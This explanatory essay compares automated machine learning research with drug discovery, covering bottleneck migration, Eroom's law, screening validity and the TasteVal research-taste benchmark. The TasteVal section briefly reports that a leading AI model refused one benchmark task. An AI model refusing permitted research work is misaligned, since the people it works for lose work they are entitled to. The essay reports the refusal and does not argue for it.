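# Automated machine learning research compared with drug discovery: where the bottleneck moves

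## The two research loops and the idea of a moving bottleneck

Drug discovery is the search for molecules that treat a disease safely, and machine learning research is the search for changes to AI models or their training that make the models more capable or cheaper to build. Researchers in both fields repeat a cycle in which they propose a candidate, build it, test it and use the result to choose the next one. Drug companies automated much of their cycle over several decades, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell. AI systems now carry out growing parts of the machine learning cycle. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one system that wrote complete research papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. These figures measure the output of text and experiments, but it is much less clear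 how far they measure progress. Drug discovery has a longer record of what happens to a research process when one of its stages becomes cheap.

### One turn of the chemistry loop

Chemists call their cycle the design-make-test-analyse loop. *Query Matters* (Williams, Pickett and colleagues, 2026) defines its stages as designing molecules to act on a chosen biological target, synthesising them, measuring their properties, and using the data to guide the next round. Pfizer's work on nirmatrelvir, the antiviral ingredient of the COVID-19 pill Paxlovid, shows what a single round involves.

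Pfizer started from PF-00835231, a compound designed against the SARS coronavirus that emerged in 2002. It blocked the main protease, an enzyme both viruses need to replicate, but the gut barely absorbed it, which ruled out a pill. Chemical groups that donate hydrogen bonds tend to hinder absorption, so the chemists designed a molecule with fewer of them. According to *The Design, Synthesis and Mechanism of Action of Paxlovid*, they swapped the part that reacts with the enzyme for a different ketone and replaced a nitrogen-hydrogen group with a ring. When they made and tested the new compound, it crossed membranes well, as *Advances in the Development of SARS-CoV-2 Mpro Inhibitors* reports, but it was weaker against the protease and less stable in metabolism. They analyzed the results and traced the loss of strength to the missing nitrogen-hydrogen group, which had bonded to a particular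 amino acid of the enzyme.

The chemists used that explanation to design the next compound. They replaced a bulky group elsewhere in the molecule with a small sulfonamide that could bond to a different amino acid, and potency recovered. Further changes led to nirmatrelvir. *Targeting SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease for Treatment of COVID-19* reports that nirmatrelvir reached half its maximal antiviral effect in infected cells at 75 nanomolar. Pfizer also had to test the compounds in infected animals and find one that stayed in the body long enough. A company executive told Michigan Public (2021) that all of this took four months.

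Ordinary projects move more slowly. A single cycle can take four to six weeks, according to Bio-IT World's *Building a Tech-Enabled Drug Discovery Pipeline at AstraZeneca* (2022). Williams and colleagues calculate a minimum of 13 days, allowing a day each for about six chemical reactions and a week for testing. They call the time allowed for the reactions a significant underestimate for difficult chemistry.

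The loop ends with a candidate that is still far from being a medicine. *Progress on COVID-19 Chemotherapeutics Discovery and Novel Technology* reports that only 20–25% of an oral dose of nirmatrelvir reached the bloodstream in rats and dogs, because a metabolic enzyme broke the drug down. Pfizer therefore paired it with ritonavir, an older drug that blocks that enzyme. A trial in healthy volunteers followed, then one in patients, where 0.8% of those who took the drug within three days of symptoms went to hospital, against 7% on placebo. US regulators authorised emergency use in December 2021, 17 months after the first synthesis, and gave full approval in May 2023, according to *The Discovery of PAXLOVID* (2024), a University of Cambridge lecture announcement. The pandemic sped this up. Williams and colleagues put the usual development time at 10–15 years, of which about four come before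 human trials, and the cost per drug at anywhere from $160 million to $4.54 billion.

### One turn of the machine learning loop

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a language model from scratch, describes the machine learning research loop as propose, run, measure, update. Someone also has to write the code between proposing and running.

A new optimiser makes a good example of a proposal. A neural network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers, its weights. At every training step the software computes a gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, and the optimiser turns that gradient into an actual update. For years most developers used one called AdamW. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps a running average of gradients M (the momentum), factors it as M = UΣVᵀ, and throws away Σ, the part that records how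 strong each direction is:

W_new = W_old − η·UVᵀ

Here W is a weight matrix and η is the step size. Every direction in the update then has equal strength, so a few directions cannot dominate the rest.

The Muon optimiser came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible, where it improved training speed by 35% over AdamW, according to the PyTorch project. The runs are very short. The blogger varunneal reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes in roughly a year, as competitors refined the optimiser.

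Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, then took Muon to larger models at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and found that its advantage shrank. The weights kept growing during training, beyond the range that the number format represents precisely. Their proposal was weight decay, a standard device that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and the code change amounts to one extra term:

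W_new = W_old − η·(UVᵀ + λ·W_old)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. To test it they trained a model of 800 million parameters (individual weights) on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), once with AdamW, once with the original Muon and once with the corrected version. The score was the error on text held out from training. Original Muon improved fastest at first, but the corrected version finished ahead of both others. The researchers concluded that unchecked weight growth had been the problem, kept the new term, and went on to the next proposal, which concerned the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes.

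In further experiments at increasing scale, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training computation, and the team then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. PyTorch lists later models that used Muon or a variant, including Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion. Scaling up also exposed another fault, in which certain internal values in the attention layers can grow until training becomes unstable. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason developers added a clipping step.

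The last stage before release is a frontier training run, at or near the largest scale a developer can afford. *No Second Run* contrasts such a run with a small trial. A trial in fine-tuning an existing model may take about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and a team can repeat it tens or hundreds of times. A full run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours over months, and most projects can pay for only one. SII and Xinxu AI stopped two pilots early, after one and three trillion tokens, before committing to a main run of 11.8 trillion.

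### The stages side by side

The table compares the two processes. The pairing of rows is an analogy based on separate accounts of the two fields. Ranges without a named source are rough because projects vary widely.

| Stage (drugs / machine learning) | Drugs: time and cost | Drugs: typical failure | Machine learning: time and cost | Machine learning: typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design / propose | Hours to days; mainly chemists' time | Better absorption costs potency | Minutes to days; staff time or model usage | Promising idea weakens once implemented (Kong and colleagues) |
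| Make / write code and run | Six days or more; labour and materials (Williams and colleagues) | A reaction fails or yields too little | Hours to days; about 10 chip-hours for a small trial (*No Second Run*) | Code runs but implements the wrong algorithm (Kong and colleagues) |
| Test / score | About a week in-house, longer outside (Williams and colleagues) | Compound works on the isolated enzyme and not in cells | Minutes to hours; usually cheap beside the run | Score rises for reasons unrelated to the goal |
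| Analyse / interpret | Hours to days; staff time | Chemists credit the wrong structural change | Hours to days; staff time or model usage | Researchers mistake better tuning for a better method |
| Animal studies / larger runs | Weeks or months per study | Poor absorption or toxicity | Days to weeks; many times the cost of a small trial | Gain shrinks with scale |
| Clinical trials and approval / frontier run and release | Years; a large part of total development cost | No benefit, or harm, in patients | Months; hundreds of thousands of chip-hours (*No Second Run*) | Instability, or a model that responds poorly to later training |

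Making a compound corresponds to both coding a proposed change and running the training, because researchers have nothing to test until they have a trained model. Most of the cost of the machine learning loop therefore falls in the same row as chemical synthesis.

### What a bottleneck is and how it moves

A bottleneck is the stage whose speed or capacity limits the output of the whole process. Suppose the stages of a cycle run one after another. The total time is then the sum of the stage times. If one stage takes a share s of the total and someone makes it k times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by

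gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and *Bridging the Gap* (Beal, 2015) applied it to the engineering of living cells. However large k becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), because the other stages still take as long as before.

Suppose a chemistry cycle takes 20 days, with 3 for design, 12 for making compounds, 4 for testing and 1 for analysis. Software that made design instant would shorten the cycle to 17 days, a 1.18-fold speedup. Making compounds four times faster would cut that stage from 12 days to 3 and the cycle to 11, a 1.82-fold speedup. Testing would then be the longest stage, though it would still take 4 days.

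Suppose a machine learning cycle takes 80 hours, again using invented figures: 8 for the idea, 40 for coding, 24 for the run (including scoring) and 8 for analysis. An AI system that wrote the code ten times faster would cut coding to 4 hours and the cycle to 44, also a 1.82-fold speedup. The run would then take up 55% of the cycle. Even instant coding would save only 4 more hours, whereas halving the run would save 12.

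This is bottleneck migration, in which speeding up one stage moves the limit to another. Published figures show the same pattern. *Three privileged scaffolds, one pipeline* describes an automated platform that completed a six-step drug synthesis in 32 hours without supervision. If that replaced the six days of synthesis in Williams and colleagues' 13-day minimum cycle, synthesis would be 4.5 times faster but the whole cycle only 1.56 times faster, and testing would take up 84% of the shortened cycle. This calculation somewhat overstates the gain because it leaves out the work of finding a route that the machine can follow.

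The slow stage also differs between projects. *Accelerating compound synthesis in drug discovery* (Nippa, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) calls synthesis a significant bottleneck, especially for complex molecules, while the trade magazine Drug Target Review reports that synthesis frequently outpaces testing. Both can be right. The imbalance is extreme in nanomedicine, where *Autonomous Nanomedicine* gives a cycle with 7 hours of synthesis, characterisation and statistics followed by an animal study of two to four weeks. Eliminating the 7 hours would shorten that cycle by at most about 2%.

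The formula assumes that each stage waits for the one before it. Many laboratories keep several batches moving at once, and then each stage's capacity matters more than its duration. A group that can make 100 compounds a week but test only 40 will get results for 40 a week (these numbers are also invented), and doubling its synthesis would only lengthen the queue for testing. The same would happen to a machine learning team whose agents write experiments faster than its chips can run them.

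### Why speed is only half the matter

*AiZynth impact on medicinal chemistry practice at AstraZeneca* (2024) gives the usual argument for a fast loop, which is that fitting more iterations into a reasonable time raises the likelihood of success. The argument holds only if researchers learn something about what works from each iteration.

Beal makes the condition precise. The time to reach a goal is the number of cycles multiplied by the time per cycle, and the number of cycles depends on how much each one narrows the search. He measures the narrowing in bits, where one bit halves the field of remaining candidates. If a problem starts with H bits of uncertainty and each cycle removes ΔH of them, then

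total time ≈ (H / ΔH) × cycle time

A laboratory that halves its cycle time but also halves what it learns per cycle gains nothing.

Beal's example is a cell engineered to make five enzymes, with about 3.8 × 10¹³ possible genetic designs, or 45 bits of uncertainty. Screening ten billion designs at random removes 0.0004 of a bit, while working out that one enzyme's level should lie in the upper half of its range removes one bit. The longest stage is not always the one most worth improving. Design takes only minutes or hours in each cycle, but Beal concludes that it is becoming the bottleneck because poor predictions lead to entire extra cycles.

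The simulation by Williams and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their software chose molecules in rounds, using a computed estimate of how well each one fits a protein in place of a laboratory test. When it chose the molecules whose predictions were least certain, 74% of its final top 50 were among the best 1% of all molecules scored. Choosing the molecules with the best predicted scores did markedly worse with the same number of additions. The computed score is only a rough guide to a laboratory result, so the simulation is better evidence about how to search than about how to find drugs.

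Whether Muon beats AdamW can depend on the test. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small models using a single chip. By measured training time, Muon won on image models and AdamW won on language models, partly because Muon's own calculations took up over half the training time. This need not contradict Moonshot AI's results, which came from larger models and measured computation instead of time. But if two teams each ran a thousand quick trials, one measuring time and the other computation, they could choose different optimisers, and running the trials faster would not resolve the disagreement. A two-minute contest run would also probably have missed the weight growth that Liu's team found in longer training. A faster loop helps only if its quick tests have predictive validity, meaning that candidates' scores correlate with the outcome that matters.

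## How the bottleneck moved in drug discovery

### Making and testing compounds became cheap

Drug companies first sped up the making and testing stages of their loop. Medicinal chemists traditionally made compounds one at a time. In combinatorial chemistry, which spread in the 1980s and 1990s, a chemist takes several sets of chemical building blocks and joins every member of one set to every member of the next. Three sets of 20 blocks give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 products from 60 starting materials. The method increased the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times, according to the review *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012), quoted in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016).

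An assay is a laboratory test that measures what a compound does, for example whether it blocks an enzyme. In high-throughput screening, robots run one assay on thousands to millions of compounds. According to the 2012 review, the cost of testing a compound library against a protein had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Researchers also found more proteins to test against, because DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure took at least a thousand times less labour than it had 50 years earlier.

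Larger screens produced more hits, which are compounds that pass a first test whether or not their effect is real. Suppose the test wrongly passes 0.5% of inactive compounds. A library of 10,000 then gives about 50 false hits, and a library of a million gives about 5,000. Someone has to retest all the hits to find the few compounds that work, a process chemists call hit triage.

Many of the real hits were also unsuitable as medicines. A compound can bind tightly to a protein in a plastic well and still fail to cross the gut wall, as Pfizer's PF-00835231 did. Christopher Lipinski, a Pfizer chemist, studied a database of known drugs and drew up guidelines, now known as the rule of five, for molecules that patients can swallow. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, lists them as a molecular mass below 500 daltons, fewer than five hydrogen-bond donors, fewer than ten hydrogen-bond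 acceptors, and a score below five for how much more readily the molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. A computer can calculate all four from a molecule's structure alone, so companies could discard unpromising compounds before making them.

### Failures moved to later and costlier stages

Kola and Landis (2004), in *Can the pharmaceutical industry reduce attrition rates?*, attributed about 40% of drug candidates' clinical failures in 1991 to poor absorption and metabolism. By 2000 that share had fallen to about 10%, and lack of efficacy and poor safety had become the leading causes.

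These are shares of all failures, so they do not show how many drugs the better chemistry saved. Suppose 100 candidates enter trials and 90 fail, 36 of them because of poor absorption or metabolism. Chemists then cut the 36 to 9, but the other 27 still fail because they are ineffective or unsafe. The share of failures due to absorption and metabolism falls from 40% to 10%, yet 90 candidates still fail.

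Those numbers are invented, but the industry's record may have been close to them. According to the 2012 review, a drug's chance of getting through clinical trials had stayed roughly constant for decades, while Scannell and Bosley report that candidates fail more often than in the 1970s. Neither account fits the idea that absorption had been the main obstacle to new drugs.

The change also made failures more expensive. A company can detect poor absorption in blood samples from a few healthy volunteers, but it usually has to treat many patients to learn that a drug does not work.

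### Eroom's law and its causes

While these techniques improved, each dollar of research spending bought fewer and fewer drugs. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, the 2012 review's central finding was that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Sixty years contain about 6.7 such halvings, so a dollar bought about a hundredth (1/2^6.7) as many drugs in 2010 as in 1950. The review called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

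Drug approvals stayed at 20–30 a year until about 2010 while spending per drug grew, according to the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Scannell and Bosley add that most of that spending goes to candidates that fail.

The 2012 review proposed four causes. The first was the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with effective old ones whose patents have expired, much as a new pop song would struggle if every Beatles record were free and listeners never tired of them. The OECD essay reports that these cheap generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies therefore turn to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. The second and third causes were regulators' falling tolerance of risk and companies' habit of adding staff and projects when profits were good. The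 fourth was that companies had overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a candidate's chances in patients.

Misplaced faith in mass screening is a fault in the research process, but generic competition, stricter regulation and overspending would have reduced the number of drugs per dollar even if every laboratory stage had improved. Eroom's law alone is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck moved.

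Regulation did, however, change how researchers choose drug candidates. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, point out that researchers between the 1950s and 1970s could move quickly from laboratory tests to human trials. Every major class of antidepressants came from giving compounds to people and observing the effects. Tighter ethical and legal standards ended much of this practice, for good reasons, and researchers now rely more on animals and cell cultures to choose candidates.

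The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, according to the OECD essay, though a doubling would reverse only one of the 6.7 halvings even if spending had stayed flat. Each new drug also has fewer eligible patients than before, partly because companies have shifted towards rare diseases. Many of these have a simple genetic cause, so they are easier to reproduce in the laboratory and suitable patients are easier to identify. The essay takes this as a sign that better tests produced the recovery. But a drug for a few thousand people counts as one approval, just as a drug for millions does, so part of the recovery may reflect a change in the kind of drug being approved.

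### Antibacterials before and after mass screening

Antibacterial research allows a closer comparison because companies pursued much the same goal with very different tests. The table compares four efforts. A lead is a compound promising enough for chemists to develop further, and a campaign is one complete screen of a library.

| Effort | Main test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerhard Domagk, around 1930 | Bacterial cultures and infected mice | Probably several hundred dyes | Prontosil, an effective drug |
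| Selman Waksman's method, 1940s to 1960s | Growth of live bacteria on a plate | Soil microbes, across the industry | Most major classes of antibiotic |
| GSK, 1995–2001 | Mainly isolated enzymes | 70 campaigns | 5 leads |
| Pfizer | Isolated enzymes and whole cells | 62 campaigns | 4 leads |

The GSK and Pfizer rows come from slides by Vallance (2014), who was GSK's head of research at the time. The other two rows come from Lewis and from Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*.

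GSK began its screening campaigns after scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome in 1995. Companies could then search for genes that many dangerous bacteria need and humans lack, isolate the protein each gene encodes, and screen for compounds that block it. In *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), GSK scientists describe evaluating more than 300 genes this way over seven years. Scannell and colleagues count 67 campaigns of up to 500,000 compounds each, probably leaving out a few that used whole cells. Those campaigns produced five leads from at most 33.5 million tests, or about 6.7 million tests per lead. None of the five led to a drug candidate that was active against many kinds of bacteria and that GSK thought worth testing in people.

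About 7% of GSK's 70 campaigns produced a lead, while Vallance puts the industry average across all diseases at 80%. Other companies did no better. Scannell and colleagues cite a count of more than 125 screens by 34 companies in which no screen yielded a credible candidate.

Finding compounds that blocked the proteins was easy, according to Lewis, but few of them could get into a living bacterium. Species such as *E. coli* have an extra outer membrane that keeps many molecules out, and pumps that expel many of those that enter. An assay on an isolated protein includes neither barrier. Some genes that bacteria need in a laboratory dish may also be unnecessary inside a patient.

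Domagk tested all of this at once in mice. In 1932 he found that a dye, KL-695, protected infected mice although it had no effect on bacteria in culture. The animal's body converted the dye into the active substance. A screen on isolated proteins, or even on bacteria alone, would have rejected it. He and his colleagues developed the dye into Prontosil, which doctors used against streptococcal infections.

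The rule of five made the later screens worse. Companies had used it to fill their libraries with molecules that the human gut absorbs well, but Lewis notes that antibiotics do not fit the rule. The filter had helped with one bottleneck, but it removed some of the compounds most likely to get past the next one.

Scannell and colleagues conclude that companies had traded predictive validity for throughput. They support this with a mathematical model in which a small loss of validity can cancel a tenfold gain in the number of compounds tested. They also consider other explanations. The screening libraries may have suited antibacterials badly, but Domagk had far less chemistry to draw on. Modern companies wanted broad-spectrum drugs, which are harder to find than a drug for streptococcal infections, but the industry had found many of them between the 1940s and 1960s using live bacteria and infected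 animals.

The comparison is still biased in Domagk's favor. Historians remember his screen because it succeeded, and a fair test would also count the small animal screens of the period that found nothing. He also searched before others had made the easy discoveries. Pfizer's results are a further reason for doubt, because its mix of whole-cell and enzyme screens did no better than GSK's mainly enzyme-based ones. We can't tell how much the whole-cell tests helped without knowing how many of Pfizer's four leads came from each type.

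Even a good test can stop finding new drugs. Waksman looked for antibiotics by growing soil microbes on plates of live bacteria and checking for clear patches where the bacteria had died. This method found most of the major antibiotic classes within about 20 years, but after that researchers mostly rediscovered known compounds. The test still worked, but the bottleneck had become the supply of new molecules.

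Companies have since gone back to screening on live bacteria, now often with robots and early checks on how each compound works. Pompliano (2007) drew a similar lesson from the failures at the time, arguing in *Antibacterial discovery: It's not about the target* that the shortage was of good leads.

### Synthesis as the slow step again

AI has made the design stage much faster. *Generate what you can make* describes programs that propose new molecular structures, score them on several properties at once and refine them. Chemists still have to make the molecules, and Nippa and colleagues described this step as the bottleneck in late 2025. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a review of AI tools in the field, also describes planning a synthesis as slow and expensive.

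Synthesis is slow again despite an 800-fold gain because design programs specify particular molecules, and each may need its own route. Combinatorial chemistry makes molecules in large numbers, but only those its reactions allow. *A Comparative Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Small Molecule Versus Peptide* notes that no single procedure works for every molecule. A complex drug may take 10, 20 or more steps, with dozens of possible reactions at each. Each step also loses material. If every step converts 80% of its input, about 11% remains after ten steps and about 1% after 20.

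Chemists reduce the problem with planning software, which works backwards from the desired molecule, splitting it into simpler pieces until suppliers sell every piece. *Generate what you can make* builds this planning into the design stage, so the program proposes only molecules a laboratory could make from materials it has in stock.

*AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* reports that the largest gains in recent successful projects came from the make stage. Its example is Insilico Medicine's candidate INS018_055. The team filtered its AI-generated designs strictly for ease of synthesis, made fewer than 80 compounds and had a candidate for mid-stage trials within 30 months. The review estimates that this was 92–98% fewer compounds than in traditional projects, which implies that those make roughly 1,000 to 4,000, and it warns that the result may not generalise. Most of the gain came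 from making fewer molecules, which makes sense if synthesis is the scarce resource but puts more weight on the scores used to choose them.

Some companies are working on every stage after design at once. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says its laboratory can go from an AI-generated design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the platform's six parts, and the others include rapid synthesis, quality control and tests in cells and mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that speeding up one stage just moves the bottleneck downstream. The 24-hour figure comes from the company and measures only speed.

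### Slow synthesis or poor tests

Scannell and Singh think the main limit is the tests used to select drug candidates. Most molecules are not useful drugs, so a poor test mostly passes bad candidates, and running it faster sends more of them into expensive trials. They argue that some early AI companies made this mistake by choosing laboratory models that suited machine learning but resembled human disease poorly. Scannell and colleagues similarly write that the bottleneck in knowledge has arguably moved from chemistry to biology. Jack Scannell is an author of both papers, as well as of the 2012 review and the 2016 model, so these works do not independently support one another. He has declared that his consultancy sells services to firms that market laboratory models.

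The OECD essay gives one reason poor tests persist. A company can patent a new molecule and keep the profits, but if it develops a better test and uses it to show that a new kind of treatment works, competitors can pursue the same treatment without paying for the test. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, according to the essay, chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

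Both views can be partly right. Slow synthesis lengthens each turn of the loop, while poor tests reduce what researchers learn from it and let bad candidates through. The views differ on how many more useful drugs there would be if synthesis became free. Under either view, more candidates would enter trials, so counting them would not settle the question. The share of those candidates that work in patients would be more informative.

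Comparing diseases could help show whether tests or synthesis is the main limit. If tests are the main limit, faster synthesis should produce many more drugs for diseases with good tests, such as many infections, and few more for diseases with poor ones, such as Alzheimer's. If synthesis is the main limit, the gains should be more even. Pfizer's rapid work on nirmatrelvir fits the first pattern, since blocking the virus in infected cells turned out to be a good predictor of benefit to patients. But this is only one case, and the pandemic sped up much more than the chemistry.

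Another way to find out would be to change the test and leave the chemistry much the same, and the history of hepatitis C comes close to this. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cell cultures, so companies had no good way to test antiviral drugs. About a decade later, researchers made replicons, shortened versions of the viral genome that copy themselves inside cultured cells without producing whole viruses. Many carried a gene for a light-producing enzyme, so the light showed how much copying was under way. Scannell and colleagues report that replicons were essential to developing all of the first wave of drugs that act directly on the virus. Earlier treatment was harsh and unreliable, but with these drugs doctors can usually cure the disease. Chemistry also improved over the period, so this was not a controlled experiment. But companies already had high-throughput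 screening in the 1990s, and it was of little use against hepatitis C without a suitable test.

Drug projects whose target has support from human genetic studies are roughly twice as likely to succeed as those without it, according to Scannell and colleagues. This suggests that knowing more about the biology matters a great deal, though diseases with clear genetic causes may also be easier to treat for other reasons.

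The most direct way to test a laboratory model would be to run drugs with known results in patients, good and bad, through it and see how closely its scores match those results. Scannell and colleagues recommend this where enough drasticallyugs have already gone through human trials. But the sample is skewed, because nearly all of those drugs had passed earlier laboratory tests. Nobody knows how many of the rejected compounds would have worked, and no ethics committee would let a company give them to patients to find out.

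## Research ideas compared with molecular design

The first stage of each loop produces a proposal, which is a molecular structure in chemistry and a description of an experiment in machine learning. Software can now generate both much faster than laboratories or chips can test them, so the harder problem is deciding which to test.

### How programs propose molecules and experiments

The design of INS018_055, Insilico Medicine's drug candidate for scarring of the lungs, began with a set of constraints. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. They wanted to block TNIK, an enzyme they had linked to the disease, so they gave a design program the enzyme's three-dimensional structure and had it propose molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP. Each molecule had to be able to form a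 hydrogen bond with one particular amino acid. The program also favoured molecules with a water-repelling group that would reach into a cavity at the back of the pocket.

The team chose among the proposals by ease of synthesis, novelty and suitability as a drug, then made and tested the compounds it chose. The first rounds produced compounds that bound TNIK strongly but dissolved poorly and broke down quickly in liver extracts. In later rounds, the team worked on these faults and arrived at INS018_055. The work took about 18 months from the search for a target to the choice of a candidate.

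Machine learning proposals have no equivalent of a protein's binding pocket, so their constraints have to come from what researchers already know. *AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes one such system, which collects papers, code and social media posts and looks for methods whose reason for working might carry over to another field. Three language models write proposals independently, and any of them can decline if it finds no real connection. Three reviewing models then assess each proposal, which needs at least two favourable reviews to go forward. In the developers' own test, one surviving idea raised a score for matching aerial images to captions from 32.84 to 34.69. The test doesn't show how the rejected ideas would have performed, and drug companies' records have the same gap for rejected compounds.

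The trade-off between validity and throughput that Scannell and colleagues found in drug screening applies to cheap proposals too, and a short formula gives its size. Suppose the true worth of proposals follows a bell curve, and someone picks the highest-rated of n proposals. If the ratings correlate with true worth at ρ (their predictive validity), the chosen proposal will on average be better than a typical one by

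gain = ρ × m(n)

standard deviations, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws. It is about 2.5 for 100 proposals and 3.2 for 1,000. With ρ = 0.5, ten times as many proposals raise the gain from 1.25 to 1.6. Improving the ratings to ρ = 0.65 achieves the same with the original 100.

The formula assumes that the proposals are independent. If they are so similar that their true values correlate at 0.75, even a perfect judge gains only half as much from choosing among them as from choosing among independent proposals.

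### How many molecules chemists still have to make

If design programs choose well, chemists should need to make fewer molecules. The best-known claim of this sort is that INS018_055 required making fewer than 80 compounds. Insilico Medicine reports that its projects from 2021 to 2024 each made and tested 60–200 molecules and took 12–18 months to reach a candidate, compared with the usual 2.5–4 years. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* describes another project that found inhibitors of a cancer-related enzyme within 30 days, after making only seven compounds, though these inhibitors were starting points, not finished candidates.

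The compound counts are uncertain. For DSP-1181, an AI-designed psychiatric drug from the company Exscientia, the same review gives 150–250 compounds, whereas *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* gives about 350. Both are far below the several thousand that the second review calls typical, so either figure supports the claim of a reduction. But Insilico's averages cover only projects that reached a candidate, and abandoning difficult projects early would lower a company's average whatever software it used. Nobody ran the same projects without AI for comparison.

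Some targets are also already well studied. An early and widely cited demonstration used a generative model to design inhibitors of the enzyme DDR1. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, critics objected that it relied heavily on earlier knowledge of which molecular features the enzyme binds, and that its published timeline left out the time spent developing the model. Ren's team likewise had access to published structures of TNIK bound to two earlier inhibitors. AI may well have reduced the number of compounds in these projects, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of prior knowledge about the target.

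A low count is also a poor predictor of whether the drug works. INS018_055 has shown signs of benefit in a trial of 71 patients, while the DSP-1181 project, run by Exscientia and its partners, ended after the first phase of human trials.

### Language models as judges of molecules

AI can also be used at this stage to choose among existing molecules. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, tested whether language models could improve such choices. They used 41,127 compounds that the US National Cancer Institute had screened for activity against HIV, of which 1,443 were active. They compared the language models with a random forest, an older machine learning method that averages the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on the screening results and tested it on compounds held back from training.

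The score rewards a method for finding active compounds and penalises it for wasting tests:

score = share of all active compounds found − share of chosen compounds that are inactive

The full version also penalizes undecided compounds, but these methods decided on every compound. When the forest could choose 5% of the collection, it found 839 of the 1,443 active compounds (58%), while a random choice found 89. About 59% of the forest's choices were inactive, so it scored −0.01.

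Basu and Chakraborty averaged the score over six budgets, from 1% to 50% of the collection. The forest scored −0.046 and random choice −0.819. Seven language models given only a text notation for each molecule scored between −0.585 and −0.861, so some did worse than chance. They did much better when they could also see and revise the forest's predictions, but the best result, with six labelled examples added, was −0.126, so the revisions had made the forest's ranking worse. Tests of three of the models on a second collection gave the same order.

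Basu and Chakraborty made the comparison uneven on purpose, to imitate a company that already has a trained predictor and is deciding whether to add a language model. The forest was trained on about 33,000 labelled compounds, while the language models were given at most six, with no tools and no instructions to reason step by step. The result is good evidence against adding a language model in this simple way. It is much weaker evidence about a new target with few measurements, where the forest would have little training data. The language models also designed no molecules, so the study does not show whether they would propose useful new ones.

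### Measuring research taste with TasteVal

Machine learning researchers seldom have thousands of measured examples of the kind of idea they are considering, so they rely more on judgment. Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a benchmark for experiment design and interpretation, but not for the choice of problem.

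TasteVal separates ideas from programming. The AI model under test acts as the Researcher and describes experiments in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so no Researcher benefits from having a better programmer. Two monitoring models check the messages in each direction. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time, and each attempt ends after 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its scores on a validation set, but its final result is based on a hidden test set.

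The eight tasks cover language and vision, and include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that solutions do not leak into training data, but they published a sample task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection has the lowest average error across all nine. Zulu supplies only about 12 million tokens but counts as much as Chinese in that average, so the Researcher must decide how often to repeat scarce text.

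For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits. Each first spent 4–16 paid hours studying the relevant literature, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The main measure compares how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed, for the same score

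If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of the two final scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but excluding that task entirely barely changes the result. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

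The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout both periods, measured on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

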